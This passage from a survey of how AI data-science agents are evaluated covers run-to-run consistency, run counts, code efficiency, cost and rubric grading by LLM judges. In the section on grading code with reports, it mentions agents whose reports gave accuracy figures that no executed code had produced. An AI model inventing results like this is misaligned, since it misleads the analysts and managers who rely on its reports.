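To assess consistency, they ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it, and measured three things. The first, outcome consistency, is how far the runs agree on success or failure. It is calculated as (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. Five successes give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The formula treats successes and failures alike, so five failures also give 1. For the PCA question above, it would give 0.96 for recognising the need for scaling and less than 0.01 for the chart.

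The second is whether the agent takes the same route. Suppose one run reads the shop's files, cleans the orders, joins the tables and counts, while another reads, joins, cleans and counts. The runs match perfectly on a measure that compares the proportions of each type of action. On the measure based on order, they score 0.5, because turning one four-step sequence into the other takes two edits. In practice, agents chose similar actions from run to run but varied the order considerably. The order can matter a lot, since joining before cleaning may duplicate records.

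The third measure of consistency is whether the runs use similar amounts of time, money and computing. The researchers divide the standard deviation of each resource by its mean, average these ratios, and convert the average, x, to a score of e^(−x). If the ratios average 0.5, the score is about 0.61.

With only five runs per task, the outcome formula makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.2, because it would sometimes succeed or fail five times in a row by luck. With 100 runs, it would average 0.01. The researchers say they want to describe the runs they observed, not estimate a wider population. That is legitimate, but it matters when comparing scores from different numbers of runs. An earlier version of the formula had a worse fault. It gave zero to every task on which the five runs didn't all have the same outcome,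 according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results site. The final paper corrects this.

Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

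The scales of the two measures exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Among the 15 agents on the tracker, accuracy runs from 16.7% to 80.0%, and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. An agent that fails five tasks in six already gets 0.69 for reliability, which leaves much less room for improvement. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that reliability may still be improving fast, even if more slowly than accuracy. They don't believe the straight-line projection, which would bring agents to perfect reliability in three years, because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the one from 99% to 99.9%.

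### When agreement misleads

Consistency is only as good as the thing compared. One of Ni and colleagues' measures is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words two texts share by the number of different words in both together. Take three one-sentence reports on the shop:

1. "Repeat purchases fell last spring because cafés stopped ordering."
2. "Repeat purchases fell last spring because households stopped ordering."
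3. "The drop came from trade accounts, which bought far less between March and May."

The first two answers share eight of ten words, so their similarity is 0.8, although they blame different customers. The first and third give the same explanation but have a similarity of zero. Ni and colleagues compare each response with the first one, so an oddly worded first run would make all the others look inconsistent. On one question, GPT-4o-mini had an average similarity of 0.83 and GPT-4o had 0.72. An analyst can learn from these scores that GPT-4o-mini repeats its phrasing more, but little about whether it repeats its findings.

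The obvious remedy is to compare the findings themselves, which is easy for numbers and lists but harder for names. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require facts from several documents. The automatic grader sometimes marked an answer wrong because it had "and" where the reference had "&". Before comparing written reports, someone has to decide which claims count as the finding. Two runs may also differ because the model made a different defensible choice in each, so a disagreement isn't necessarily an error.

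A more serious objection is that a model can be consistently wrong. For one question, Ni and colleagues requested a histogram of course ratings, and in all 100 runs the chart cut off part of the range and failed the criterion for axes and scales. Under Rabanser and colleagues' formula, this counts as perfect consistency. On the tracker, the agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one with 50.3% accuracy has 0.55. This may also explain why harder questions made GPT-4o less stable in Ni and colleagues' test but made some models on GAIA more stable. As tasks get harder, an agent first fails occasionally, which lowers its consistency, and later fails every time, which raises it.

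Evaluations should report both accuracy and consistency, since nobody in this debate proposes to replace the first with the second. There is also a good argument that consistent errors are easier to deal with. If the agent always fails to remove a shop's cancelled orders, the analyst can find the mistake once and add a sentence to the prompt, but if it fails in only one run out of five, she has to check every report.

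Disagreement between runs can also warn of wrong answers, though imperfectly. Mehta counted how many different sequences of actions an agent used over its ten runs of a question. Accuracy was 82–87% on questions with one or two sequences, and 41–65% on questions with four or more. For three of the four models, answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points, to 87–88%. But they then answered only 54–62% of the questions, presumably the easier ones, since difficult questions produce both disagreement and errors. Answering every question by majority vote added at most two points. On 5.5–10% of the questions, agents reached wrong answers through similar steps in nearly every run, and neither voting nor filtering can catch those errors.

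A last objection is that models will become reliable once they are accurate enough. This is trivially true at 100% accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues reply that agents are far from that point on realistic tasks, and that high-stakes unsupervised work would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of the remaining errors stopped mattering. The exact threshold is a matter of judgment, and 99% would probably be enough for the shop's sales report.

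### How many runs are enough

If an agent succeeds on a question with probability p, the success rate over n runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The error is largest when p is 50%:

| Runs | Standard error at a 50% success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points |
| 10 | 16 points |
| 25 | 10 points |
| 50 | 7 points |
| 100 | 5 points |

Halving the error in an average takes four times as many runs. With only five runs, an agent that succeeds half the time at random will succeed at least four times in about 19% of tests, and will look quite dependable. In a study from another field, *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026), researchers had a model rate one image 5,000 times. The spread of the average rating shrank at the expected rate, and they chose to use 50 runs. More runs always reduce the error further, so the right number depends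 on how much error the user can accept.

These figures apply to one question. A benchmark averages over many, and there the case for repetition is much weaker. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, with two versions of the prompt. They split the variance of a benchmark score into two parts:

Variance of the score = (1/N) × (B + W/R)

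N is the number of tasks and R is the number of runs per task. B measures how much success rates differ between tasks, and W measures how much outcomes vary between runs of the same task. Adding tasks reduces every term, including W/R, which is the only term that more runs per task would reduce.

For the median model, the variance between runs of the same task (W) was about a third of the variance between tasks (B). Unlimited runs would therefore narrow its confidence interval by only 14%, or 23% for the model that varied most. For the median model, three runs per task would already narrow the interval by 9%, while tripling the number of tasks would narrow it by 42%. Repetition helps so little because models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the tasks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues recommend running each task two or three times, which is enough to estimate W, and spending the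 rest of the budget on new tasks.

Their problems were short, and the temperature was low, at 0.3. Agents on longer tasks can vary more. About 20% of the problems in this study had mixed results over five runs, compared with 37% for DeepSWE-preview. Creating new tasks with reliable answer keys is also expensive, as DataSpace reports, while rerunning an existing task takes only computing time.

The smaller the difference between two agents, the more runs it takes to detect. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, an agent's best and worst scores over ten runs of the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and a one-point improvement about 36, while a single run can be enough for ten points. Mehta simulated single-run comparisons of four models and got the order wrong 29.3% of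 the time, mostly because some of the models were close. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of agents in production work, reports a margin of only ±1.83 points for its best agent's overall score after three runs, but in one domain the standard deviation between runs was 4.72.

A hundred runs per question is therefore far more than a leaderboard needs, and it can be expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 runs used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per run. At that rate, running 41 questions 100 times would take about 1.7 billion tokens per model. Bjarnason and colleagues admit that repetition is a burden for university groups like their own, but argue that choosing the wrong model or line of research costs more in the end. Short questions are much cheaper. Mehta puts the cost of three runs of one of his questions at 3 to 15 cents.

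Many test runs make more sense for a single request that an organisation will use repeatedly. If the agent produces the shop's weekly figures correctly five times out of five, the analyst can be 95% confident only that its success rate is above 55%. To be equally confident that the rate is above 95%, she would need 59 successes in a row. Doing 59 runs is reasonable if the report goes out every Monday unchecked, but a few are probably enough if she reviews every report before the manager sees it, because she will catch some of the errors.

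## The case for measuring the efficiency of the code

Suppose the analyst has tested the agent enough to trust it with the Monday report. She saves its script, and the shop now runs it every week without the agent. The figures are always right, but the script takes twenty minutes when a better one would take five seconds. An evaluation of only accuracy and consistency would miss this problem, because the script is perfect on both.

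The shop pays for the agent only when it gives the agent a task, but it pays for a slow script every time the script runs.

If one session with the agent costs $0.60 and a rented server costs $1 an hour, each script costs $0.60 to write. Over a year, the slow script costs about $17 to run and the fast one about 7 cents. If the agent redid the whole analysis every Monday, its sessions alone would cost about $31 a year. These sums are all small for the shop, but if the analyst has to wait for the slow script, she loses about 17 hours a year.

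### How correct code can be slow

The *DSEffi-Bench* team gives an example from pandas, the usual Python library for working with tables. Suppose the shop wants to know, at each order, the largest amount that the customer has spent on any order so far. If `df` is the table of orders and `k` is the column that identifies the customer, either of these lines will do it:

- `df.groupby('k').cummax()`
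- `df.groupby('k').apply(lambda g: g.cummax())`

"Cummax" is short for cumulative maximum. The line without `apply` passes the whole table to compiled code, which goes through the orders once and keeps track of the highest value so far for each customer. The line with `apply` splits the table into one small table per customer, calls a Python function on each, and joins the results. Both lines give the same output, but every call has some overhead. If the overhead is a tenth of a millisecond, the calls for 50,000 customers add five seconds.

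The team estimates that the difference in speed is about tenfold, and it will grow with the shop's number of customers. Language models often write the slower line because `apply` works with almost any function, while the faster line requires finding the built-in pandas method for this exact job.

### How DSEffi-Bench measures speed

The benchmark's 1,000 tasks come from Stack Overflow posts written between 2021 and 2025. The team searched for posts that combined one of 21 library tags, such as "pandas", with one of 21 keywords, such as "slow" or "vectorize". Each post also needed at least one vote, 50 views and an accepted answer.

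| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Search by tag and keyword | 17,257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 keeps questions about making data science code faster | 5,850 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 keeps posts whose answer gives a reproducible speed-up | 4,360 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 turns posts into tasks with tests, and GPT-5.4 rejects poor ones | 2,301 |
| Two researchers work through the 1,247 best tasks and write reference solutions | 1,000 |

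For each task in the last step, the two researchers each wrote a solution, starting from the accepted answer. They then kept the faster solution or combined the two. About half of the final reference solutions (50.3%) use a different strategy from the accepted answer.

They dropped 247 tasks because the wording was ambiguous or the reference solution wasn't clearly faster than a naive one. The benchmark therefore contains only problems where someone wanted more speed and a faster method exists. It measures how well models find such methods, but not how often an ordinary analysis needs one.

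Each task has about 39 tests. Roughly 27 check correctness on modest inputs and corner cases, and 12 are stress tests on larger inputs. A solution fails if any output differs from the reference solution's, or if any test takes more than five seconds. The prompt specifies only that the solution must be correct, though the task description may mention speed because it preserves the intent of the original post.

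The team runs each correct solution four times on each test, discards the first run as a warm-up, and averages the times of the other three. It then averages over all the tests to get one time per solution. When the team repeated this procedure on the same code, the results typically varied by about 4%.

To turn times into scores, the team pools all the correct solutions to a task. The pool includes up to four solutions from each of 16 models and the human reference, or about 29 solutions on average. A score called Beyond then places each solution between the slowest and the fastest in the pool:

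Beyond = (log t_max − log t) / (log t_max − log t_min)

Here t is the solution's time, t_max is the slowest time and t_min is the fastest. Suppose t_max is 10 seconds and t_min is 0.1 seconds. (The five-second limit would rule out a 10-second solution, but round numbers make the arithmetic easier.) A solution that takes 1 second scores (1 − 0) / (1 − (−1)) = 0.5. Without the logarithms, it would score (10 − 1) / (10 − 0.1) = 0.91.

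| Time | Log scale | Linear scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 s | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 1 s | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 5 s | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| 10 s | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The team took the idea from Mercury, an earlier benchmark that uses a linear scale, and added logarithms because the times vary widely. On the median task, the slowest correct solution takes 14.5 times as long as the fastest, and on a tenth of the tasks it takes at least 522 times as long. On a linear scale, 46.6% of the correct solutions would score above 0.95, which would make them hard to tell apart. On the log scale, halving the time always adds the same amount to the score for a given task.

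One could object that the log scale treats the difference between 10 seconds and 5 as equal to the difference between 0.2 and 0.1, although an analyst would care about the first and hardly at all about the second. The choice of scale has little effect on the ranking here, since only two of the 120 pairs of models change order.

More importantly, each score depends on the other solutions in the pool. If a new model solved the example task in 0.01 seconds, the one-second solution's score would drop from 0.5 to 0.33 even though its code hadn't changed. The team therefore advises recalculating every model's scores whenever a new model is added. Older published scores are then no longer comparable with the new ones.

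### Results for 16 models

The benchmark reports three figures for each model. Pass is the share of tasks solved. Beyond is the average score over all tasks, with unsolved tasks counted as zero. Beyond given Pass is the average score over solved tasks only, and is meant to separate speed from correctness. Beyond equals Pass multiplied by Beyond given Pass.

| Model | Pass | Beyond | Beyond given Pass |
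|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.9% | 48.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 44.6% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.1% | 30.4% | 54.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.2% | 29.6% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 17.1% | 7.3% | 42.6% |
| Human reference | 100% | 86.6% | 86.6% |

GPT-5.4 solved 47 more tasks than GPT-5.4-mini, but the two models' code was equally fast. Kimi-K2.5 solved far fewer tasks than DeepSeek-V3.2 but scored 19.4 points higher on speed. The team uses these two comparisons, the most striking ones, to argue that correctness is not enough to judge efficiency. Across all 16 models, however, Pass and Beyond given Pass have a correlation of about 0.82, so models that solve more tasks tend to write faster code. Kimi-K2.5 is the main exception.

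The gaps are also smaller in practice than they look. On a task with the median spread of 14.5, a lead of 19.4 points means the code runs about 1.7 times as fast, and the human reference's 13-point lead over Kimi-K2.5 means it runs about 1.4 times as fast. The humans also had some advantages, since they had seen the accepted answer, could choose the faster of two solutions, and dropped some tasks on which they couldn't clearly beat a naive approach.

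A score restricted to solved tasks may overrate a model that solves only the easier ones. On the 68 tasks that use PyTorch, a library for neural networks, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite has a Beyond given Pass of 84.2%. That is higher than the score of any other model or the human reference (78.7%), even though it has the lowest overall scores for both correctness and speed. It solved only 19 of the 68 tasks, probably ones for which fast code was easy to write.

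The team responded by comparing models in pairs, using only tasks that both had solved. A model wins a task if its code is at least 10% faster. Against its 15 opponents, GPT-5.4 won an average of 45.9% of these comparisons and lost 23.7%, while Kimi-K2.5 won 43.6% and lost 22.2%. The team also recalculated the scores of six selected models on the 131 tasks that all six had solved. Kimi-K2.5 scored 76.7%, GPT-5.4 73.5% and the other four between 55.1% and 70.9%.

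This comparison is good evidence that Kimi-K2.5 doesn't owe its high score to an easier set of tasks. It doesn't establish that Kimi-K2.5 writes faster code than GPT-5.4, which won slightly more of its direct comparisons. Tasks that six models can all solve are also likely to be easy, so the comparison gives little information about speed on hard problems.

### Five causes of slow code

To find out why some correct code is slow, two researchers compared the slowest and fastest model-written solutions to each task. They found 868 tasks on which the slowest solution took more than 1.5 times as long as the fastest, and sorted them by cause.

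| Cause | Example | Share of tasks | Median slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding what a library already offers | Three nested loops to measure distances between points, when the SciPy library has a function for it | 23.3% | 5.1× |
| Doing more computation than necessary | A general routine for the determinant of a 2×2 matrix, when ad − bc is enough | 20.9% | 11.6× |
| Storing or copying data wastefully | Copying a table many times to insert rows, when the code could fill in a prepared array | 20.2% | 2.9× |
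| Looping in Python | Adding up the neighbours of each cell in a grid one cell at a time | 19.2% | 10.6× |
| Using heavy tools for a light job | Compiling a function for a calculation that takes a few milliseconds | 16.5% | 14.4× |

The `apply` example belongs to the first row. Each pair contains the fastest and slowest of up to 64 solutions, so the slowdowns are much larger than an analyst would normally see from choosing one model over another.

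Weaker and stronger models write slow code for different reasons. When an open-weight coding model wrote the slowest solution, the cause was a Python loop in 29.6% of cases, compared with 7.3% for the leading closed models. The closed models were more often slowest because they used heavier tools than the task needed (29.3% of cases, compared with 9.3% for the open-weight models). For GPT-5.4, this was the cause in 45.5% of cases.

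In one of these, GPT-5.4's code for multiplying and adding two tables of numbers took 218 times as long as another model's. The team blames GPT-5.4's extra checks and its import of PyTorch inside the function, which is repeated on every call. That explanation seems incomplete, because Python keeps a loaded library in memory, so repeating an import is normally very quick.

The team then tried to make the models' code faster with a method called Effi-Learner. A program times each line of a correct solution, gives the model these times and prompts it to write a faster version. The program keeps the new version only if it is faster and still passes the correctness tests. After three rounds, Beyond given Pass rose from 65.0% to 72.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 73.6% to 85.5% for Kimi-K2.5. When the prompt also included a guide to the five causes, the scores reached 77.9% and 88.3%.

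With the guide, Kimi-K2.5 scored higher on the two fifths of tasks it can solve than the human reference did on the whole benchmark. It could write faster code when asked, so a lack of knowledge evidently did not explain all of its original shortfall. However, the guide came from solutions to the same tasks and may help less on new ones. The number of correct solutions also fell, from 577 to 566 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 402 to 393 for Kimi-K2.5, and analysts would rarely accept new errors to save a few milliseconds.

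The other attempt used several cheap models together. For each library, the team chose the three open-weight models that had done best on older tasks, ran all three on each new task, and submitted the fastest correct solution. On the 304 newest tasks, this combination passed 69.4% and had a Beyond given Pass of 74.1%, at $0.004 per task. Claude Opus 4.6 with three attempts did slightly better on both (72.0% and 74.6%) but cost 13 times as much. Both methods need tests to identify the correct solutions, but an analyst with a new question usually has no such tests.

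### When speed matters for a script that runs once

On the benchmark's own inputs, differences in running time are too small to notice in a single run. The median reference solution takes 1.8 milliseconds on a correctness test and 25 milliseconds on a stress test. A script that took a hundred times as long on the stress test would still finish in 2.5 seconds, and any solution that takes more than five seconds fails.

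Real data can be far larger, and the question is then how the running time grows. Suppose three scripts each take 0.05 seconds on 4,000 orders, and the shop runs them on four million:

| Where the time goes | Time on four million orders |
|---|---|
| A fixed start-up cost | 0.05 seconds |
| The same small cost for every order | 50 seconds |
| A comparison of every order with every other order | About 14 hours |

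All three could have the same Beyond score on the small file. Using heavy tools has the largest median slowdown of the five causes, but much of the added time is fixed and will hardly matter to an analyst who runs a script once on a large file. Unnecessary computation is a more serious problem because it can grow much faster than the data.

Scripts meant to run once tend to run several times. The agent may run its code repeatedly while it looks for errors, and the analyst may change the 90-day limit to 60 and run it again. Slow code can also lead to a wrong or missing answer. In the DataSpace tests, Li and colleagues stopped any command after 180 seconds and any task after 30 minutes, so an agent whose script took twenty minutes would have had to find another method or fail.

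Memory can matter more than speed, because a script that runs out of memory gives no result, but DSEffi-Bench's scores cover only time. For one-off work, it might be more useful to test whether the script finishes on a file of realistic size within the analyst's time and memory limits. Finer differences in speed become worth measuring when the script will run every week or on much more data.

### What the agent costs

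For most single requests, an analyst will notice the agent's price before the speed of its code. In *DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark of 641 problems on which language models grade the work out of ten, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score, 8.16, and cost about $1.08 per task. That was roughly 150 times the price of MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored about 7.64 and cost about $0.007 per task.

Two newer comparisons, DataSpace (August 2026) and *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026), use questions with stricter marking. The second tested seven models on 1,514 tasks from five benchmarks and calculated the cost from list prices in October 2026.

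| Source | Model | Result | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DSAEval* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.16 out of 10 | $1.08 |
| *DSAEval* | MiMo-V2-Flash | 7.64 out of 10 | $0.007 |
| Li and colleagues | Grok 4.5 | 66.34% | $0.169 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.63% | $0.200 |
| Li and colleagues | MiMo-V2.5 | 39.27% | $0.011 |
| Sourati and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 69.6% | $8.46 |
| Sourati and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.8% | $0.60 |
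| Sourati and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.3% | $1.49 |
| Sourati and colleagues | GLM-4.7-Flash | 14.9% | $0.055 |

Costs are comparable only within each source, because the tasks and the agents' software differ. Even so, the cheapest models look much worse here than in DSAEval. MiMo-V2.5, a later model from the same family as MiMo-V2-Flash, was 27 points behind Grok 4.5. It is still cheaper per correct answer, at about 3 cents compared with 25, but that figure leaves out the work an analyst would have to do to find the wrong answers, which were about 60% of the total.

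Among the top-ranked models, paying more gains very little accuracy. GPT-6 Astra cost 14 times as much as Claude Opus 5.5 but was only 0.8 points more accurate.

Cost is also hard to predict from token count, running time or price per token alone. GPT-5.6 Sol used 74.2% fewer tokens than Grok 4.5 and finished 39.2% sooner, but cost more because its tokens were more expensive. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 per token, but it cost more than twice as much per task. On one of the five benchmarks, Sonnet used about 28 model calls per correct answer, and Opus used about seven.

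Attempts to save tokens can also raise costs. Sourati and colleagues tested compaction, in which the agent replaces its growing record of the work with a short summary after every step. The prompts stayed small, but writing the summaries took extra calls, and costs rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8, depending on the type of model. GPT-5.5's cost rose from $0.34 to $2.67 per task because it kept rechecking results it already had. On one question, it had recorded the right answer by the ninth call and then used about 300 more actions to verify it.

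The cost of the same task also varies between runs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared four runs of each of 500 programming problems and found that the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest. More expensive runs often produce worse results. For five of the six models in the DataSpace tests, failed tasks used 1.2 to 3.2 times as many tokens as successful ones, so a spending limit would mostly cut off runs that were already going wrong.

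## The case for grading reasoning, code and report with rubrics

An evaluator can measure accuracy, consistency, speed and cost without reading the report. Supporters of rubrics think these measures miss most of the product. The marketing manager gets a document with a method, findings, charts and an explanation, and any of these can be bad while the others are good. An agent might define a repeat purchase sensibly but join the tables wrongly, or calculate everything correctly but draw a conclusion that the numbers don't support. Supporters therefore think an evaluation should grade the method, code, findings and writing separately.

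The usual tool is a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A rubric doesn't have to specify one right conclusion, so both analysts in the kitchenware example can score well. However, a person or a model has to judge whether the report meets each criterion.

### Marking agents like students

*Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (Hughes and Alexander, 2026) adapts an assignment for upper-year undergraduates at the University of Toronto. Each student picks a dataset from the city's open data website, writes scripts to download, clean and test it, and tells a story about it in a short paper. Anyone should be able to reproduce the whole project from the files. Hughes and Alexander collected 40 finished projects with the students' permission. Two people marked each project independently on 17 categories worth 45 points. When they disagreed, they settled the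 mark by discussion and made the rubric more detailed.

| Group | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 10 | Title, abstract, introduction |
| Analysis | 10 | How the data came about, choice of variables and cleaning, discussion of results |
| Reproducibility | 9 | Documented code, tests of the data, author, date and link |
| Graphs | 8 | Summary table, figures, captions |
| Referencing | 4 | Citations and cross-references |
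| Writing | 4 | Grammar and tone, and no banned words such as "crucial" |

The rubric describes what earns each mark. For example, the measurement category covers how something in the real world became an entry in the dataset. A thorough and specific explanation earns two points, a shallow one earns a single point, and a vague or missing one earns none.

Hughes and Alexander then used the human marks to build an automatic grader on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared its marks with the human ones on some of the projects and adjusted the prompts and settings where the two differed. The grader marks one category at a time and receives only the files relevant to that category. They instructed it to ignore jargon and wordiness and to give the lower mark when in doubt. Its totals came within 10% of the human totals, and when it marked each project ten times, the standard deviation averaged 1.2 points.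 This last check included the projects used for tuning, so the grader may do somewhat worse on new work.

Seven models each produced five projects, and the grader marked every project three times. The models had more help than the students because they chose from three datasets, worked through nine separate steps, and got another try when a step failed.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% |
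| GPT-5.2 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% |
| Grok-4 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59% |
| Llama 4 | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 32% |

At the university, 80% is the boundary between a B+ and an A−, and good upper-year students typically score around 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 passed this threshold, and Gemini 3 Flash just missed it. Five projects per model are too few to reliably rank models with similar scores, so Hughes and Alexander treat the order as indicative. But the gap between the top and bottom models is too large to be luck. All five of Claude Opus 4.6's projects scored between 84% and 87%, while GPT-4o's scored between 13% and 48%.

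The scores for single categories are more useful than the totals. Models did best where they could follow a template. Many got full or nearly full marks for the title, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 98% for its tests of the data. It got only 82% for the introduction, 80% for the section on the data and 70% for the abstract, which is supposed to be about four sentences long. No model got full marks for the abstract. Hughes and Alexander say the weaker sections were not badly written and had the right words, but contained little information. Many models did poorly on measurement, which requires knowing how a dataset relates to the world. There were exceptions to the pattern. For example, Gemini 3 Pro got no marks for cross-references, which need correct syntax more than judgment.

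None of the 17 categories in this rubric gives points for correct numbers as such. When the grader marks the discussion, for instance, it has the source of the paper but not the data or the cleaning script. If an agent had counted some of the shop's orders twice, a well-organised paper about those orders could still score above 80%. A rubric like this one can therefore add to a test of accuracy but can't replace it.

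### Separate marks for reasoning, code and result

*DSAEval* gives more weight to the findings. Its problems come from Kaggle notebooks and textbooks. GPT-5 and Grok-4 drafted a question, a line of reasoning and an answer from each solved example. Two experts checked the drafts and kept about a quarter, rejecting vague questions among others. *DSAEval* calls the reference answers "soft ground truth" because an agent can use a different method and still get a high mark.

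LLM judges give each attempt three marks out of ten. The reasoning mark is for a suitable method, the code mark is for complete and correct steps, and the result mark covers numbers, conclusions and charts. The overall score is a weighted sum:

Overall = 0.3 × reasoning + 0.3 × code + 0.4 × result

Suppose two agents analyse the fall in the shop's orders from returning customers. The first chooses a good method and writes clean code, but mixes up the two springs in its report and says that orders rose. The second chooses a crude method and writes clumsy code, but correctly reports that orders fell.

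| Agent | Reasoning | Code | Result | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 9 | 2 | 2.7 + 2.7 + 0.8 = 6.2 |
| Second | 6 | 6 | 7 | 1.8 + 1.8 + 2.8 = 6.4 |

The totals are almost equal, although the manager could use the second report and the first would mislead her. A developer can use the separate marks to see which part of the agent to fix. But someone deciding whether to send a report may not be able to tell from the total that it would mislead its reader.

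Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest of the 13 models tested (8.16), followed by MiMo-V2-Pro (7.91) and GPT-5.2 (7.71), and Ministral-3-14B scored lowest (5.18). The best models scored about 8.3 on ordinary data analysis, but the average across all models was only 6.03 on prediction and forecasting.

The judges also explain their marks, which a program that only checks whether answers are right can't do. The developers sorted the explanations for 8,308 imperfect attempts. Judges cited incomplete coverage of the request in 52.1% of them, problems with charts or interpretation in 41.8%, and weak methods or statistics in 35.3%. An attempt could have more than one of these faults.

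Grading the code together with the report can also expose invented results. The developers found reports with accuracy figures that no executed code had produced, sometimes after the code had failed. The judge records whether the report matches the code, but this true-or-false label isn't part of the scoring formula. It would make sense for a mismatch to cap the score, since few analysts would want a well-reasoned report with made-up numbers.

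### From a loose request to specific criteria

A judge has less room for error when the criteria are specific. In *DataSciBench*, Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026) made their criteria as specific as they could, turning most of them into small programs. Their 222 prompts often combine several tasks, such as cleaning a table, calculating statistics and drawing a chart. For each part of a prompt, they specified an intention (the type of task), a function (what to measure) and code that measures it.

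One prompt asks the agent to draw a stacked bar chart of wine data and save the processed data to a file. A data completeness function checks the cleaning step. It calculates the share of non-empty cells in the agent's file and returns true if that matches the share in the reference file. The benchmark has 519 test cases built from 25 such functions.

An agent gets two points for a step that succeeds and follows the instructions, one for a step that runs but doesn't follow them, and none for a failed or missing step. The completion rate is the points earned divided by the maximum, so an agent that scores 2, 2 and 1 on three steps has a rate of 5/6, or 83%. The completion rate makes up 65% of the final score, and the rest comes from fully successful runs, five of the functions, and a model's grades for the charts.

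The checks need reference answers, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini produce several candidates for each prompt. For 167 prompts adapted from an older coding benchmark, they kept answers that passed the benchmark's tests and that people had rechecked. For the other prompts, they looked for agreement between the candidates. Six of the researchers then verified the results, and three of them cross-checked any doubtful cases.

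Narrow checks are reliable, but they can miss what matters in the task. A file of wrong numbers would pass the completeness check if the right share of its cells were filled. A single reference file also could not match every good answer to the manager's question.

Lei et al. probably have the best solution to this problem. In DAComp's 100 open-ended analysis tasks, experts divide each question into requirements and list several valid paths to meeting each requirement. Every path has its own criteria. For the shop, one path might include trade accounts and another might leave them out, each with its own expected figures. An LLM judge matches the agent's report to the closest path and applies only that path's criteria, so both analysts could get full marks.

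The average task has about 13 paths and 22 criteria. Accuracy accounts for 66% of the rubric, insightfulness for 20% and completeness for 14%. At least three annotators worked on each question, which makes such rubrics expensive. To check for missing paths, answers were sampled from five different models, and the list covered every approach the models had used. The rubric has looser criteria for judging whether a method not on the list is sound, so credit for an unusual but good idea still depends on the judge recognising it.

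Lei et al. grade readability, depth and charts by comparison, because it is hard to say in advance what a readable report looks like. The judge rates the agent's report as better than, the same as or worse than each of five existing reports. The score is the number of "better" verdicts minus the number of "worse" verdicts, divided by five, with a minimum of zero. A report that beats three, ties with one and loses to one scores (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4.

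### Scoring insights

In these benchmarks, an insight is a finding that goes beyond a single number, such as "the discount brought in people who bought once and left". InsightBench measures how many of the insights on its reference lists an agent finds. In *InsightEval*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025) object that this measure does not penalize false insights, so an agent can only gain by adding claims. They also found errors in the lists. One task had two reference insights that both said most hardware problems concerned printers, so a single finding could earn credit twice.

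Their own benchmark has 1,000 insights and measures recall and precision. For recall, a model compares each reference insight with everything the agent reported and records the best match, and the scores are then averaged. Precision works in the other direction and starts from each of the agent's insights. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference list for the shop contains two insights, the loss of the cafés and the effect of the discount. An agent reports four insights. One matches the loss of the cafés perfectly, and the other three match nothing. Recall is 1/2, precision is 1/4 and F1 is 0.33. If the agent had reported only the matching insight, F1 would have been 0.67.

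The three unmatched insights may be wrong, but one of them may be a true and useful finding missing from the reference list. Precision is the same in either case. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure novelty separately, to credit insights that are not on the list. This is the right idea, but someone then has to decide whether a new claim is true and worth knowing, with no reference to compare it with.

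### How well LLM judges agree with people

Most of these methods depend on an LLM judge, because human marking is slow. *DSAEval* provides the most detailed check of such judges on data science work. Three doctoral students in data science marked all 641 of Gemini 3 Pro's attempts and agreed on the marks. *DSAEval* compared these with the marks from three candidate judges, using the mean squared error (the average of the squared differences). Its square root gives a typical error in points.

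| Judge | Mean squared error | Typical error | Average mark for Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.86 | 0.9 points | 7.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.9 points | 7.06 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 4.53 | 2.1 points | 8.92 |
| Human consensus | – | – | 7.28 |

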